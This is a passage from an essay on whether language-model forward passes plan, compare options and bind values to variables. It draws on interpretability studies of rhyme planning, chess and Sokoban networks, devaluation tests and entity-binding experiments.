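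The 14-billion-parameter Qwen-3 model got "an" right in more than 80% of the cases that needed it, while the two smallest models always wrote "a". Inside the model, features for "accountant" were active at the word "is" and fed features that promote "an". Switching them off made "an" less likely in cases the model had got right, and multiplying them by five made it much more likely in cases the model had got wrong. Boosting random features did not help.

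Two other explanations are possible. The "accountant" features might directly raise the probability of "an" because the two words often occur together. But when Hanna and Ameisen changed those features while freezing all the others, the effect on "an" became much weaker, so most of it passes through intermediate steps. The network might also treat "an accountant" as one long word. This is less plausible for their second task, where "There were 5 dogs but 4 left. Now there" must be followed by "is" because one dog remains.

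The dog example is closer to the route question than the rhyme example is. The number 1 is not in the prompt, so the network has to compute it and then use it to choose the verb. Models below 14 billion parameters could often do the subtraction but still wrote "there are 1 dog", so the result affected the number they wrote but not the verb. Even in the successful model, though, the state represents a single target. The remaining dog is also a fact in the story, so the network doesn't have to distinguish a supposition from what it treats as true.

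### Criteria for planning, and a case they let through

Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, tried to turn "planning" into something a program can check on any prompt. A feature has to pass two tests:

- Future-token encoding: the feature's output direction, multiplied by the unembedding matrix, ranks some later token of the answer among its top few.
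- Precursor influence: subtracting a multiple of that direction from the residual stream changes the next token, changes at least one token between it and the later one, and removes the later token from the answer.

If a feature passes the first test but matters only just before the later token, the researchers label it improvisation. They give no verdict when the later token already appears in the prompt or when the intervention produces nonsense.

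They applied this method to the 2-billion-parameter model Gemma-2-2B. Given the carrot line, the model finished with "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit", and no feature passed both tests. The features that promote "habit" mattered only at the last word, so the model improvised its rhyme. In 60 short programming tasks that the model solves, the researchers found planning in 13 and improvisation in 11, and could not assign either label to the other 36.

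One planned case illustrates both the tests and a weakness in them. The task is to compute the n-th tetrahedral number, and the model uses the formula $n(n+1)(n+2)/6$. A feature that promotes "2" is active before the model opens the first bracket. Suppressing it makes the model write a different, wrong program in which "2" never appears, so the feature passes both tests. But the earliest such feature is in the first layer, at the word "find" in the opening words "Write a function to find". Attention only runs backwards, so the network's state there is the same for every task that opens with those words and can't contain a plan for this formula. Suppressing that feature disrupts something the model needs, but it doesn't remove a plan.

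A more convincing case is the task of arranging digits into the largest possible number. There the feature promotes "sort" and appears in layer 17, after the full description of the task. Without the feature, the model never sorts the digits and the program fails.

The version of Gemma-2-2B without instruction training adds some evidence about alternatives. On the tetrahedral task, it had features for "2" and for a minus sign, which belongs to a wrong formula, and it wrote the wrong formula. When the researchers suppressed the minus-sign features, the model wrote the correct one. So the network held two candidates and used both, much as Claude 3.5 Haiku did with "rabbit" and "habit". Again, the candidates are single tokens, and there is no evidence that the model represented whether either formula would give the right number.

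### Valid paths the model did not take

Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Planning in Language Models*, looked directly for options that a model considers but doesn't choose. They trained small transformers, with the architecture of the smallest GPT-3, to find a path between two points in a network. Each problem has two correct paths and one decoy, no two of which share an intermediate point. For the problems the model solved, they measured how strongly its activations, before it wrote anything, were related to the correct path it didn't write.

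Their measure is mutual information, which is how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another:

$$I(Z_A; Z_B) = \sum_{a,b} p(a,b)\,\log\frac{p(a,b)}{p(a)\,p(b)}.$$

Mutual information is zero when two quantities are independent. Activations have too many dimensions for a reliable estimate, so the researchers first trained another network to compress each block of activations, and each path, into one of a limited set of codes. They report the activations' mutual information with the unused correct path divided by their mutual information with the decoy. A ratio of 1 would mean that the activations carry equal information about both.

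| Paths | Training target | Ratio, unused path to decoy | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short (4 points) | Next token | 7.60 | 92% |
| Short (4 points) | Several tokens | 6.29 | 88% |
| Long (6 points) | Next token | 1.45 | 60% |
| Long (6 points) | Several tokens | 1.82 | 85% |

The preference for the valid alternative is strong for short paths and slight for long ones. These figures are averages over a set of problems, and the researchers changed no activations, so the study shows that information about a second option is present but not whether the model uses it. A network could also produce these figures without treating the second path as a choice. If it marked every point on a valid route, it would carry information about both correct paths and little about the decoy.

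The same study measured how far ahead the activations reach. On sentences from an artificial grammar, the information about later steps fell to about a fifth of its starting value within ten tokens. On short paths, the activations held more information about the second intermediate point than about the first, which the researchers compare to working backwards from the goal. So the planning horizon depends on the task, and training on several tokens at once changed it little. (How long a path a fixed number of layers can search is a separate question.)

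### Look-ahead in a chess network

The strongest evidence about outcomes comes from chess rather than language. Leela Chess Zero is an engine that combines a neural network with a search through possible moves. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) studied the network without the search. It is a transformer that treats each of the 64 squares as a language model treats a token, and it computes a probability for each legal move in one pass. They found that activations on the squares of future moves had unusually large effects on the network's current move, and that some attention heads carry information from those squares back to the square of the first move. A simple probe could predict the best move two turns ahead with 92% accuracy in positions where the network finds a single best line.

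Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, extended this to the fifth and seventh moves of a line, counting both players' moves, though the signal for the seventh was weak. A probe could find the opponent's replies, but replacing the activations on their squares had no significant direct effect, so the network's computation doesn't look like that of a player who imagines each reply in turn.

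Cruz then selected 609 puzzles in which the network gave each of two good lines a probability of about one half. Disrupting the square of one line's third move often raised the odds that the network would play the other line's first move. One important head moved information from the third move to the first separately for each line. The network therefore represented both options together, along with information about where each led, and that information influenced its choice. Of all the experiments here, this one comes closest to what the mark requires.

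The evidence for look-ahead in chess networks still has gaps. Cruz writes that he cannot definitively tell true planning from sophisticated pattern matching, and the network may have learned that certain arrangements of pieces go with certain later moves. Even if a network looks ahead, the result may not determine its move. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) repeated the analyses of Jenner and colleagues on "forgotten" puzzles to find out whether look-ahead fails there or runs normally but is overridden by something else. According to its subtitle, learned priors override look-ahead. Finally, a network that only plays chess can show that a transformer is able to look ahead, but not that a language model does so when asked about bridges.

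### The sceptic's argument

Someone who doubts that any of this is more than reaction can argue as follows.

1. Training to predict text strengthens any internal link that helps with later words.
2. Lines that end in similar sounds often occur together, so training can link the end of "grab it" to "rabbit".
3. The "rabbit" state at the line break is therefore a learned association with words already in the prompt, which happens to fire early.
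4. A learned association that fires early is a response to present input, and doesn't represent an alternative.

The first three premises are probably true, but the interventions count against the fourth. If the "rabbit" state were only an early tendency to write "rabbit", removing it should change the last word and leave the rest of the line alone. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, it changed the words in between as well. The "green" experiments are even harder for the sceptic to explain. Nothing in a first line about moonlight calls for "green", yet the model wrote a line about a meadow that leads up to it. An association can explain why "rabbit" appears at the line break, but not why the network can write a line that leads up to a word an experimenter put there.

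This reply works only where researchers intervened and the words in between changed. It fails for the feature at "find" and for the line break in Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, where the rhyme was decodable but replacing it had almost no effect. In both cases the sceptic has the better explanation.

The sceptic can also argue more narrowly that the input merely triggers the network's representations of possible actions, whereas full deliberation in Sloman's sense requires a system to build them. "Rabbit" and "habit" are existing words that the sound calls up. Interventions show what a state does afterwards, but can't show that the network constructed it. The rhyme evidence therefore doesn't seem to me to answer the sceptic. The chess evidence is better because a line of moves at least has parts, but Cruz's caveat applies to exactly this question.

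The absence of planning in a model with 2 billion parameters is weak evidence about much larger models, because signs of planning tend to increase with size in the work of Hanna and Ameisen, Maar and colleagues, and Ma and Rui. The open models discussed here have at most 70 billion parameters.

### What the two routes would need

Suppose a model answers the route question with a full sentence: "Because of the closure, the faster route is B." An experimenter might find a state for "B" before the first word, suppress it, and see both the opening and the final letter change. The model would then pass the tests of Nainani and colleagues. But a model that follows the rule "closed, so pick the other" could pass them too, since the rule produces the answer early and the model can then write the sentence around it. A planned answer therefore doesn't show that the model estimated either journey.

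Better evidence would combine the dog example with the two-line chess puzzles. It would show that the model represents a total for route A that the prompt doesn't contain, and that it has a separate state for each route, with the odds shifting when an experimenter disturbs one of those states.

Even then, an experiment would need to show that the network keeps the supposition separate from the facts. One test would change the prompt so that the bridge is open today and route A takes 10 minutes, but a closure would add 30, and then ask how long A takes now and how long it would take with the bridge closed. The answers should be 10 and 40. An intervention inside the forward pass that turns the 40 into 50 should change the second answer but not the first. The rhyme experiments include no such test, because a planned rhyme is a word the model goes on to write, and the network never has to keep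 it separate from a competing fact.

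## Comparing alternatives and selecting one

A mechanism has this mark of deliberation when it scores its options on a common standard, each score reflects what the option would lead to, and the scores determine the choice. For example, a traveller who knows that route A would take 40 minutes and route B 25 must still compare the two times and choose a route based on them. The standard here is travel time, while a chess player's might be the chance of winning.

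A race between activations, as in Sloman's proto-deliberative systems, also puts the options on one scale and selects the one with the highest number. But these numbers come from present triggers and past training, and they can stay the same while the outcomes change. An evaluator calculates its scores from predicted outcomes, so a score changes as soon as the value of an outcome does.

### Two agents at a drinks machine

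Suppose a drinks machine has two levers. The left lever delivers tea 80% of the time, the right lever delivers coffee 60% of the time, and otherwise nothing comes out. Tea is worth 5 points and coffee 10. An evaluator multiplies the chance of each drink by its value:

$$Q(\text{left}) = 0.8 \times 5 = 4, \qquad Q(\text{right}) = 0.6 \times 10 = 6.$$

It pulls the right lever. A second agent knows nothing about drinks. It keeps one number $h$ for each lever and, after each pull, moves that number a tenth of the way towards the points $r$ it has just received:

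$$h \leftarrow h + 0.1\,(r - h).$$

After many pulls of both levers, the second agent's numbers hover around the average rewards, which are also 4 and 6. It therefore pulls the right lever too, so an observer couldn't tell the agents apart by which lever they pull. Reinforcement learning researchers call the first agent model-based and the second model-free.

Now coffee falls in value to 2 points, and both agents must choose before tasting it again. The evaluator's score for the right lever drops to 1.2, so the evaluator switches to the left. The habitual agent's numbers are still 4 for the left lever and 6 for the right, so it pulls right. It has to experience the worse coffee before it can change. On average, its number for the right lever after $n$ more pulls is $1.2 + 4.8 \times 0.9^n$, which first falls below 4 after the sixth pull.

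The crude rule "if a drink has lost value, pull the other lever" can produce the same choice as the evaluator here. But if coffee falls only to 8 points, the right lever is still worth 4.8 and remains the better choice, while the rule would switch away from it.

| Value of coffee | Scores (left, right) | Evaluator | Habitual agent | Switching rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4, 6 | Right | Right | Right |
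| 2 | 4, 1.2 | Left | Right | Left |
| 8 | 4, 4.8 | Right | Right | Left |

The habitual agent and the switching rule each get two of the three cases right, so an experimenter needs both the large and the small change to rule them out.

### The devaluation test

Psychologists use the same manipulation to tell goal-directed action from habit. *Place vs. Response Learning* recounts that Adams, Dickinson and others began doing this in the 1980s. Experimenters usually train an animal to work for food, then pair the food with an injection of lithium chloride, which makes the animal ill. They classify the learned behaviour as a habit if the animal later continues it, and as goal-directed if the animal stops.

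Feeding an animal until it has had enough is a gentler way to devalue food. *Goal-directed actions and habits in head-fixed mice* trained mice to press a lever for one flavour of a liquid food. The mice had 45 minutes' access to that flavour before one test and to a different flavour before another. Mice with limited training pressed less after filling up on the flavour they had worked for. General fullness can't explain the difference, because the mice ate similar amounts both times.

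The lever delivers nothing during these tests, so the agent can't learn the outcome's new value by pulling it. In the drinks machine example, the habitual agent needed only six pulls to find out that coffee had become worse, and after that it would have looked like an evaluator. *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* gives the same reason for testing people without feedback.

One version for people is close to something a language model could face. In *Impairments in goal-directed action and reversal learning*, participants learned that tilting a vending machine left or right produced different outcomes, and had to answer six test questions in a row correctly to show they knew which tilt produced which outcome. The experimenters then told them that one outcome was now worth fewer credits, as someone could tell a model in a prompt, and the participants chose without seeing any results.

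The test can mislead in both directions. Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026), in *The evaluation of devaluation*, argue that weak devaluation leads researchers to mistake goal-directed actions for habits. The bottom row of the table is an example, since an evaluator that still prefers the coffee has no reason to switch. Habits are also hard to produce on demand. *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* reports five experiments, run between 2011 and 2016, in which repetition failed to make people more habitual.

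Time pressure is another way to reveal habits, on the theory that a habit produces a response before goal-directed thinking can withhold it. In *Does time pressure reveal habits?*, people had to respond exactly on the third of three beeps, and the cue appeared 0 to 1.2 seconds before that beep. Devaluation gave different results from a second method, in which people have to learn new responses to old cues. Forbidding a language model to write out its reasoning applies similar pressure, though it limits the number of passes rather than the time.

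### Proposal, promotion and action

The AI researcher Oliver Sourbut instead divides deliberation into three parts. A system proposes candidates based on its current state, promotes some and demotes others according to some criterion, and then acts on the outcome. He defines a reaction as the degenerate case with exactly one candidate, which leaves nothing to promote. On this account, a thermostat's response is a reaction.

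Sourbut counts natural selection as a deliberator, because mutation proposes variants and survival promotes the fitter ones. He also counts a climbing plant that sends out tendrils in several directions and grows where one finds support. He calls the analysis speculative. In his account, the promotion step can sort the candidates directly, without first working out how good each one is.

The winner-takes-all network that selects fighting or fleeing therefore counts as a deliberator for Sourbut, while Sloman would call it proto-deliberative. It has two candidates, activations that promote one over the other, and an action. Sloman also requires the network to represent what fighting or fleeing would lead to, but Sourbut does not. The habitual agent at the drinks machine also deliberates by Sourbut's definition, since it holds a number for each lever and picks the lever with the higher number.

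Read literally, the definition also covers every forward pass. The vocabulary supplies the proposals, the logits promote some of them, and the sampling step acts. Sourbut says much the same of reinforcement-learning systems that choose from a fixed list of actions, and suggests the argument could extend to a classifier that picks one category at its last stage. But he also lists most generative systems as reactive because they produce one idea without evaluating several, so a language model fits both descriptions.

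His distinction between hard-coded and learned deliberation helps here. Engineers built the final softmax into the transformer, and it ranks the vocabulary even when the weights are random.

Another of Sourbut's points makes good performance weaker evidence that a network compares alternatives. Gradient descent, the procedure that trains neural networks, produces only one proposed change at each step, yet it can match natural selection with far fewer resources because that proposal is usually good. Similarly, a network whose first candidate is nearly always right can perform well with little comparison.

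### Where selection happens inside a pass

A forward pass has three kinds of step that favour some numbers over others, and each can either compare options or merely weight inputs.

The softmax inside an attention head usually just weights inputs, as when a head at the end of the route prompt attends to "closed". But suppose that earlier layers have stored route A's total at one position and route B's at another, and that the head's match score for each position is minus one tenth of the total stored there. If the scores are −4 for A and −2.5 for B, the softmax gives A a weight of 0.18 and B 0.82, so the head mostly copies "B". If the delay falls to 10 minutes, A's score becomes −2 and its weight rises to 0.62. This head would be comparing outcomes on a common standard, using the same equation that other heads use to look up a word.

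The feed-forward sublayer works through gating. Each unit adds up its weighted inputs, and a simple kind of unit outputs the total if it is positive and zero otherwise. A unit that detects "closed" and then favours B compares one input with a threshold, whereas a unit with a weight of +1 on A's total and −1 on B's total compares the two routes, provided that attention has already brought both totals to one position. This second unit computes 40 − 25 and outputs 15, which can raise the score for "B". With the shorter delay, it computes 20 − 25 = −5 and outputs zero.

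The final softmax always ranks options in a sense, since each token is something the model could write next. It ranks them by how strongly the network favours each as the continuation. If the two travel times determined the scores for "A" and "B", the softmax completes a comparison that began in earlier layers, but if the word "closed" determined them, it only shows which of two competing responses was stronger.

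### Google against Apple in GPT-2

*Competition of Mechanisms* (Ortu, Jin and colleagues, 2024) examines how two possible answers compete inside GPT-2 small, a 12-layer model from 2019. Asked to complete "iPhone was developed by", the model writes "Apple". The researchers put a false statement first: "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. iPhone was developed by". A copying mechanism then favours "Google", while stored knowledge favours "Apple". Across 10,000 prompts of this kind, the model favoured the word from the prompt over the stored fact 96% of the time.

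To see how it won, Ortu and colleagues multiplied the output of each component by the unembedding matrix, which shows how much the component adds to each token's logit. They then took the difference:

$$\Delta = \text{logit}(\text{Google}) - \text{logit}(\text{Apple}).$$

The early layers hardly affected the choice between "Google" and "Apple". Attention sublayers in the later layers had most of the effect, and several heads shifted the choice strongly toward "Google". Two late heads shifted it the other way and accounted for about 70% of the network's total effect in that direction. These two heads also attended to the word "Google", and they lowered its score but did little to raise the score of "Apple".

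When the researchers multiplied those two heads' attention to that word by five, changing 2 of the network's 33,264 attention values, the true answer won 50% of the time instead of 4%. In Pythia, a model with 6.9 billion parameters, changing three values raised the rate from 30% to 50%.

The two answers compete on a common scale, and the result determines the model's answer, but this looks much more like a race than an evaluation. Each component raises or lowers a token's score. The study found nothing that represents what would follow from either answer, such as contradicting the user's redefinition or stating a falsehood.

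Dotsinski, Thakur and colleagues (2025), in *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"*, repeated the work and found further signs of a race. They asked GPT-2 the same thing as a question ("What company developed iPhone?") so that the model could no longer just finish a repeated sentence. The share of true answers rose from 5% to almost 50%, although the meaning hadn't changed. When they replaced "Redefine" with "Fact Check", which might be expected to invite doubt about the claim, the model gave the true answer only 3% of the time, less often than with "Redefine". They point out that journalists often put "Fact Check" above an article that has found evidence for a claim, so the phrase may encourage copying.

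When they boosted the two opposing heads fivefold on the question version, more than 1,300 of 4,329 prompts produced neither company. If the network had been comparing "Google" with "Apple", lowering "Google" should usually have left "Apple" on top. But such a crude change may have disrupted other things as well.

Dotsinski and colleagues reproduced the main findings, with corrections. The original study had meant to include only prompts for which GPT-2's top answer was true when the false statement was removed. Only 5,179 of the 10,000 prompts met this condition, so Dotsinski and colleagues filtered the data again. Many prompts were about products such as "Microsoft Office 2007", whose names reveal the answer. In the newer Llama 3.1 8B, the two answers still competed, but the researchers could not find a small set of heads that decided the result. Disabling the main copying head, or boosting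 the two heads that most favoured the fact, raised the share of true answers only from 15% to 22%. Either larger models spread the competition over many components, or this way of reading logits misses the important ones.

### Chess moves scored one at a time

In chess, a common standard is easy to state. Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, trained transformers to imitate Stockfish 16, an engine that evaluates moves by searching through possible continuations. In their main version, the network receives a position together with one legal move, and estimates the player's chance of winning after that move. It spreads its estimate over 128 bands between 0% and 100%, and ordinary code takes the average $\hat{Q}$. The code repeats this for every legal move $a$ in position $s$ and plays the best one:

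$$\hat{a}(s) = \arg\max_{a} \hat{Q}(s, a).$$

A chess position has about 30 legal moves on average, so choosing one takes about 30 forward passes. The largest network, with 270 million parameters, reached a grandmaster-level rating of 2895 in fast games against people on the website Lichess, but only 2299 against other programs. Memorization can't explain this strength, because almost every new game soon reaches positions that were not in the training data.

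The system as a whole meets every part of the mark. It scores each move by the same standard, the chance of winning after that move, and selects the move with the highest score. But code outside the network does the comparison. Each forward pass evaluates only one move, so the grandmaster rating is evidence that a pass can evaluate an option, but not that it can compare several.

Ruoss and colleagues also trained a version that receives only the position and outputs a probability for each of 1,968 possible moves, so selection does happen within one pass. In tests with small networks of 9 million parameters, this version solved 66% of chess puzzles, against 83% for the version that scores each move separately. This gap may be due to the amount of training data rather than to any advantage of comparing options explicitly. Each position supplies one best move but many scored moves, so the scoring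 version had learned from roughly thirty times as many examples. When Ruoss and colleagues gave all versions the same amount of data, the results largely supported this explanation.

The common standard in the scoring version can also be too coarse to separate winning moves. The training data gave every forced win a score of 100%, so a checkmate in three moves and one in five fall into the same band. As a result, the program sometimes switched between winning plans and risked a draw. To prevent this, the researchers had Stockfish choose whenever the top five moves all scored above 99%.

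A later network selects among all the moves in a single pass and plays at a similar level. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) studies this network, a 15-layer version of Leela Chess Zero that won all five of its games against a human rated above 2100 without search. Its strength doesn't show whether it evaluates each move before ranking them. Cruz's experiments on an earlier Leela network, in which disturbing one line of play often raised the odds of the other, are better evidence on that point.

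### Plans in a Sokoban network

Sokoban is a puzzle in which a player pushes boxes onto targets in a small maze, and a careless push can make the puzzle unsolvable. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied a network that learned Sokoban by trial and error, with no built-in model of how the maze works. The network is recurrent, not a transformer. It feeds its internal state back into itself three times before each move, so it can revise a plan in a way that the fixed sequence of layers in a transformer's forward pass does not allow.

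Bush and colleagues set three conditions for planning: an agent must form plans, evaluate them by predicting their consequences, and act under their influence. To test the first, they trained probes to predict, for each square of the maze, whether the agent would later step onto it and whether it would push a box off it, and in which direction. The probes did far better on the network's activations than on the raw picture of the maze. When they made the agent wait five steps before moving, which gave it 15 extra rounds of computation, the plans they decoded became more accurate.

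For the third condition, they built mazes with a short route and a long one. They added a vector meaning "never" to the squares of the short route, and a vector for the correct direction at the start of the long one. The agent then took the long route in 90% to 99% of cases, depending on the layer they changed. When the choice was where to push a box, the method succeeded in 56% to 81% of cases. With random vectors, the average success rate was at most 34%.

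The evidence for evaluation is thinner, and Bush and colleagues describe it as qualitative. They give examples in which the decoded plan starts with an obvious route that won't work and then changes to a longer one that does. The route experiment doesn't strengthen this evidence, because it removes the short route from the plan and leaves nothing to compare the long one with. A test modelled on devaluation would keep both routes available and penalize the short one.

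Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, partly worked out how a recurrent Sokoban network revises its plans. The network stores future moves as activations, and its connections extend these paths forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. When a path runs into an obstacle, the obstacle produces a negative value that travels back along the path and erases its last few steps, so that another path can emerge. The activation falls because of where the path leads, which doesn't happen in an ordinary race between triggers. But this mechanism only separates paths that work from paths that don't, and choosing the shorter of two workable paths would require a score for each.

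Recurrence may not be essential, since Bush and colleagues also report evidence of planning in a Sokoban agent with a ResNet, a feed-forward network that, like a transformer, adds each layer's output to a running total.

### Devaluation in a single prompt

The closest established test for language models is the two-step task, which distinguishes model-based from model-free choice in people. A player pulls one of two levers and is taken to one of two rooms, where there may be a reward. Suppose the left lever leads to the red room 70% of the time and the blue room 30%, while the right lever does the reverse. The player pulls left, lands in the blue room by chance, and wins. A model-free player then pulls left again because pulling left won a reward, while a model-based player pulls right because the right lever is more likely to lead back to the blue room.

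Most people do some of both. *Cognitive Effort in the Two-Step Task* (2025) describes the usual way to model this, with a weight $w$ between 0 and 1:

$$Q = w\,Q^{\text{MB}} + (1 - w)\,Q^{\text{MF}}.$$

The full formula also includes a term for people's tendency to repeat their last choice. If the blue room is worth 1 and the red room 0, the model-based values are 0.3 for left and 0.7 for right. If the model-free values are 0.6 and 0.4, the player switches to the right lever when $w$ is above one third.

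Centaur is a language model fine-tuned to predict people's choices in psychology experiments, including this task. According to *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026), a critique of how people interpret such models, a system doing the task needs to learn gradually from feedback, evaluate the first choice using an internal representation of which lever leads where, and remember that choice until the outcome arrives. The critique also cites evidence that people rely less on the model-based strategy when something else occupies their working memory. But a rule such as "after a win in the unexpected room, switch levers" would produce the telltale choice without estimating the value of either room.

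*Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) lists devaluation among the tests for people, but it measures whether models apply the abilities they have to the goal they are given.

A devaluation test for a single pass could use the drinks machine. The prompt would begin with a record of fifty pulls in which the right lever had earned the most, then give the chances and values of both drinks, state that coffee is now worth 2 points, and ask for one word, "left" or "right". The record would push a copying mechanism like the one Ortu and colleagues found toward "right". A model that answers "left" here, but "right" when coffee falls only to 8, would do better than both the habit and the switching rule.

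An intervention would then have to show that the scores determine the choice. The experimenter could copy the vector that seems to carry coffee's new value from the 2-point run into the 8-point run, which should change the answer from "right" to "left". As in the route example, a third prompt would check that the vector doesn't simply encode the answer "left". In that prompt, tea would be worth only 1 point, and the same vector should leave the answer at "right", since the left lever would score 0.8 against the right lever's 1.2.

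## Binding values to variables

Binding links each value to its role or name. Without it, the evaluator at the drinks machine can have all the right numbers and still choose wrongly. If it attaches coffee's 10 points to tea and tea's 5 points to coffee, it scores the left lever at 8 and the right at 3, and pulls left instead of right.

A system choosing between only two levers could use fixed slots, with one place reserved for each lever's score and both places wired to a comparison. But deliberation is most useful when the options are new, and a system with one slot per familiar plan has no slot for a new one. Suppose a commuter who has only ever cycled the whole way to work considers cycling to the station and taking the train. She has to put "bicycle" in the role of a first leg, which it has never filled before. The procedure that adds up the legs must also work whatever fills them, which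 makes it non-content-specific in Shea's terms.

### The argument from systematicity

In 1988 Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn used this ability to recombine to argue against connectionism, the view that neural networks are good models of the mind. Their argument has five steps:

1. Thought is systematic. Anyone who can think that John loves Mary can also think that Mary loves John.
2. This is no coincidence, so a theory of the mind has to explain why the two abilities come together.
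3. Classical symbol systems explain it. They build complex representations out of simpler ones, and their processes respond to the form of a representation whatever its parts mean. Both thoughts have the same parts and the same form.
4. A network without such parts could learn to represent one of the thoughts and not the other, so its design doesn't explain why people can think both.
5. Networks of this kind therefore fail as theories of thought. A network that did have such parts and processes would just be a way of building a classical system.

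O'Reilly, Petrov and colleagues, in *How Limited Systematicity Emerges*, dispute the claim that thought is this systematic. People easily work out whose age to check in a bar, but do much worse on the same logical task in abstract terms. O'Reilly and colleagues accept that people can come close to full systematicity in logic and algebra, and that the networks of the 1980s could not. They place mechanisms on a scale from a lookup table to a purely combinatorial system, which processes each feature independently and so can handle any new combination but cannot handle exceptions. They place human thought between these ends, with some brain areas closer to one and some to the other. On this view, a transformer doesn't need perfect binding to match a person.

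Whether the network is really a classical system matters less here than it did to Fodor and Pylyshyn. If a forward pass binds values to variables, it has this mark of deliberation either way.

### Smolensky's reply in numbers

In 1990, Paul Smolensky proposed a way to build structured representations out of ordinary vectors. To bind a value to a role, he multiplied every number in the value's vector by every number in the role's vector. The products form a grid called a tensor product, and the network adds up the grids for all its bindings.

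Take two roles, "A's time" and "B's time", with the vectors $r_A = (0.6, 0.8)$ and $r_B = (0.8, -0.6)$. These have length one and are at right angles to each other. Let $f_{40} = (1, 2)$ stand for 40 minutes and $f_{25} = (3, 1)$ for 25 minutes. The representation of both facts is

$$S = f_{40}\,r_A^{\top} + f_{25}\,r_B^{\top} = \begin{pmatrix}0.6 & 0.8\\ 1.2 & 1.6\end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix}2.4 & -1.8\\ 0.8 & -0.6\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}3 & -1\\ 2 & 1\end{pmatrix}.$$

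To look up A's time, the network multiplies this grid by $r_A$:

$$S\,r_A = (3 \times 0.6 - 1 \times 0.8,\;\; 2 \times 0.6 + 1 \times 0.8) = (1, 2) = f_{40}.$$

Multiplying by $r_B$ gives $(3, 1)$, the vector for 25. If A takes 25 and B takes 40, the grid has the rows $(2.6, 1.8)$ and $(2.2, -0.4)$, and multiplying by $r_A$ now gives $(3, 1)$. Adding the two value vectors would give $(4, 3)$ in both cases, losing the information about which variable has which value.

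The lookup is exact because the role vectors are at right angles. If they overlapped slightly, with a dot product of 0.1, looking up A's time would give $(1, 2) + 0.1 \times (3, 1) = (1.3, 2.1)$, which is the vector for 40 with a little of the vector for 25 mixed in. Some overlap is unavoidable when there are more roles than numbers in each role vector.

Any value can fill any role under this scheme, so a network that can represent one arrangement can represent the reverse. This answers the claim that vectors can't have recombinable parts. But Smolensky designed the scheme by hand, so it shows what a network could do, not what training on text produces. Fodor and Brian McLaughlin objected in 1990 that the parts of such a pattern aren't present in it the way words are present in a sentence, and so can't cause anything. In a trained network, an experimenter can test this by changing one part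 and checking whether the output changes to match.

### How attention can bind

A transformer keeps a separate vector for every token, so it doesn't have to pack several numbers into one grid. It only needs labels that match each number to its route. Suppose the prompt is "Route A takes 10 minutes. Route B takes 25 minutes. How long does route B take?" Attention could find the answer as follows:

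1. In an early layer, a head at "25" attends to the "B" before it and copies a label for B. The vector at "25" now contains both the number and the label. The same head at "10" copies a label for A.
2. When the question mentions B, other heads carry B's label to the last position, where the answer has to appear.
3. In a later layer, a head turns the label at the last position into its query and the labels at "10" and "25" into keys.
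4. The query matches the key at "25", so the head copies the number stored there.

Suppose the labels are $(1, 0)$ for A and $(0, 1)$ for B, and the head's learned matrix scales the query for B to $(0, 4)$. The match scores are 0 at "10" and 4 at "25", which the softmax turns into weights of about 0.02 and 0.98. If noise changes the query to $(1.5, 2.5)$, the weights become about 0.27 and 0.73, so more than a quarter of what the head copies comes from "10", the wrong number.

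Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, call this pattern a lookback. They call the label at the last position the pointer, the matching label beside the number the address, and the number the payload. The lookback suits a network that processes text from left to right, because the network can store each fact with an address before it reads any question about that fact. A lookback takes more than one serial step, since a head can only match labels that earlier layers have written.

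If a network binds this way, swapping the labels at "10" and "25" without changing the numbers should make it answer 10 for route B.

### Exchanging the labels

Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, made this exchange in LLaMA-30B, an open model with 30 billion parameters. Their prompts stated that Alice lives in the capital city of France and Bob in the capital city of Thailand, then asked for each person's city. Their hypothesis was that the vector at each country is a sum,

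$$Z = f(\text{country}) + b(k),$$

where $b(k)$ is a label for the $k$-th pair that doesn't depend on the country. A similar sum applies to the people. Feng and Steinhardt estimated the difference between the two labels by averaging over 500 samples, then added it to one vector and subtracted it from the other. They scored the answers against the original text.

| Labels exchanged | Accuracy for the first person | Accuracy for the second person |
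|---|---|---|
| None | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Countries only | 0.00 | 0.03 |
| People only | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| Both | 0.97 | 0.99 |

The bottom row is the most convincing because the two changes cancel out. If they had simply damaged the network, two would have done more harm than one. Random vectors of the same size had no effect.

The labels also worked in other tasks. Feng and Steinhardt removed the labels from a version with three people and inserted labels from other tasks. Accuracy was 0.88 with the task's own labels, 0.80 with labels from a task about fruits and 0.71 with labels from a task about coloured shapes, where chance is 0.33. With labels from a task with short biographies, it was only 0.47. In one question-answering task, the model used a different mechanism, which they call direct binding. They also found that the model confuses labels that lie close together, much as overlapping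 role vectors mix their values in Smolensky's scheme.

These results meet the test for binding, since swapping the links without changing the values also swapped the answers. But the prompts had only two or three pairs, and the experiments did not determine what the labels contain.

### Order, names and direct pointers

In the stories that Prakash and colleagues wrote, two characters each fill a container with a drink, and the question is what one of them believes a container holds. In Llama-3-70B, the labels for characters and containers record whether each came first or second in the story. The network copies the labels of each drink's character and container to the vector at that drink.

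To check this, they copied the vector at the last position from a run on a second story into the run on the original. In the original story, the answer was "coffee" and the other drink was beer. The second story had different drinks and listed the characters in the opposite order, and its answer was "tea". After layer 56, copying the vector made the model answer "tea" in all 80 stories, so by then the vector contained the answer itself. Between layers 34 and 52, copying it consistently produced "beer", which isn't the right answer in either run. A vector that already contained the answer would have produced "tea", so at these layers it must have carried something like "the first drink", which later layers then looked up in the original story.

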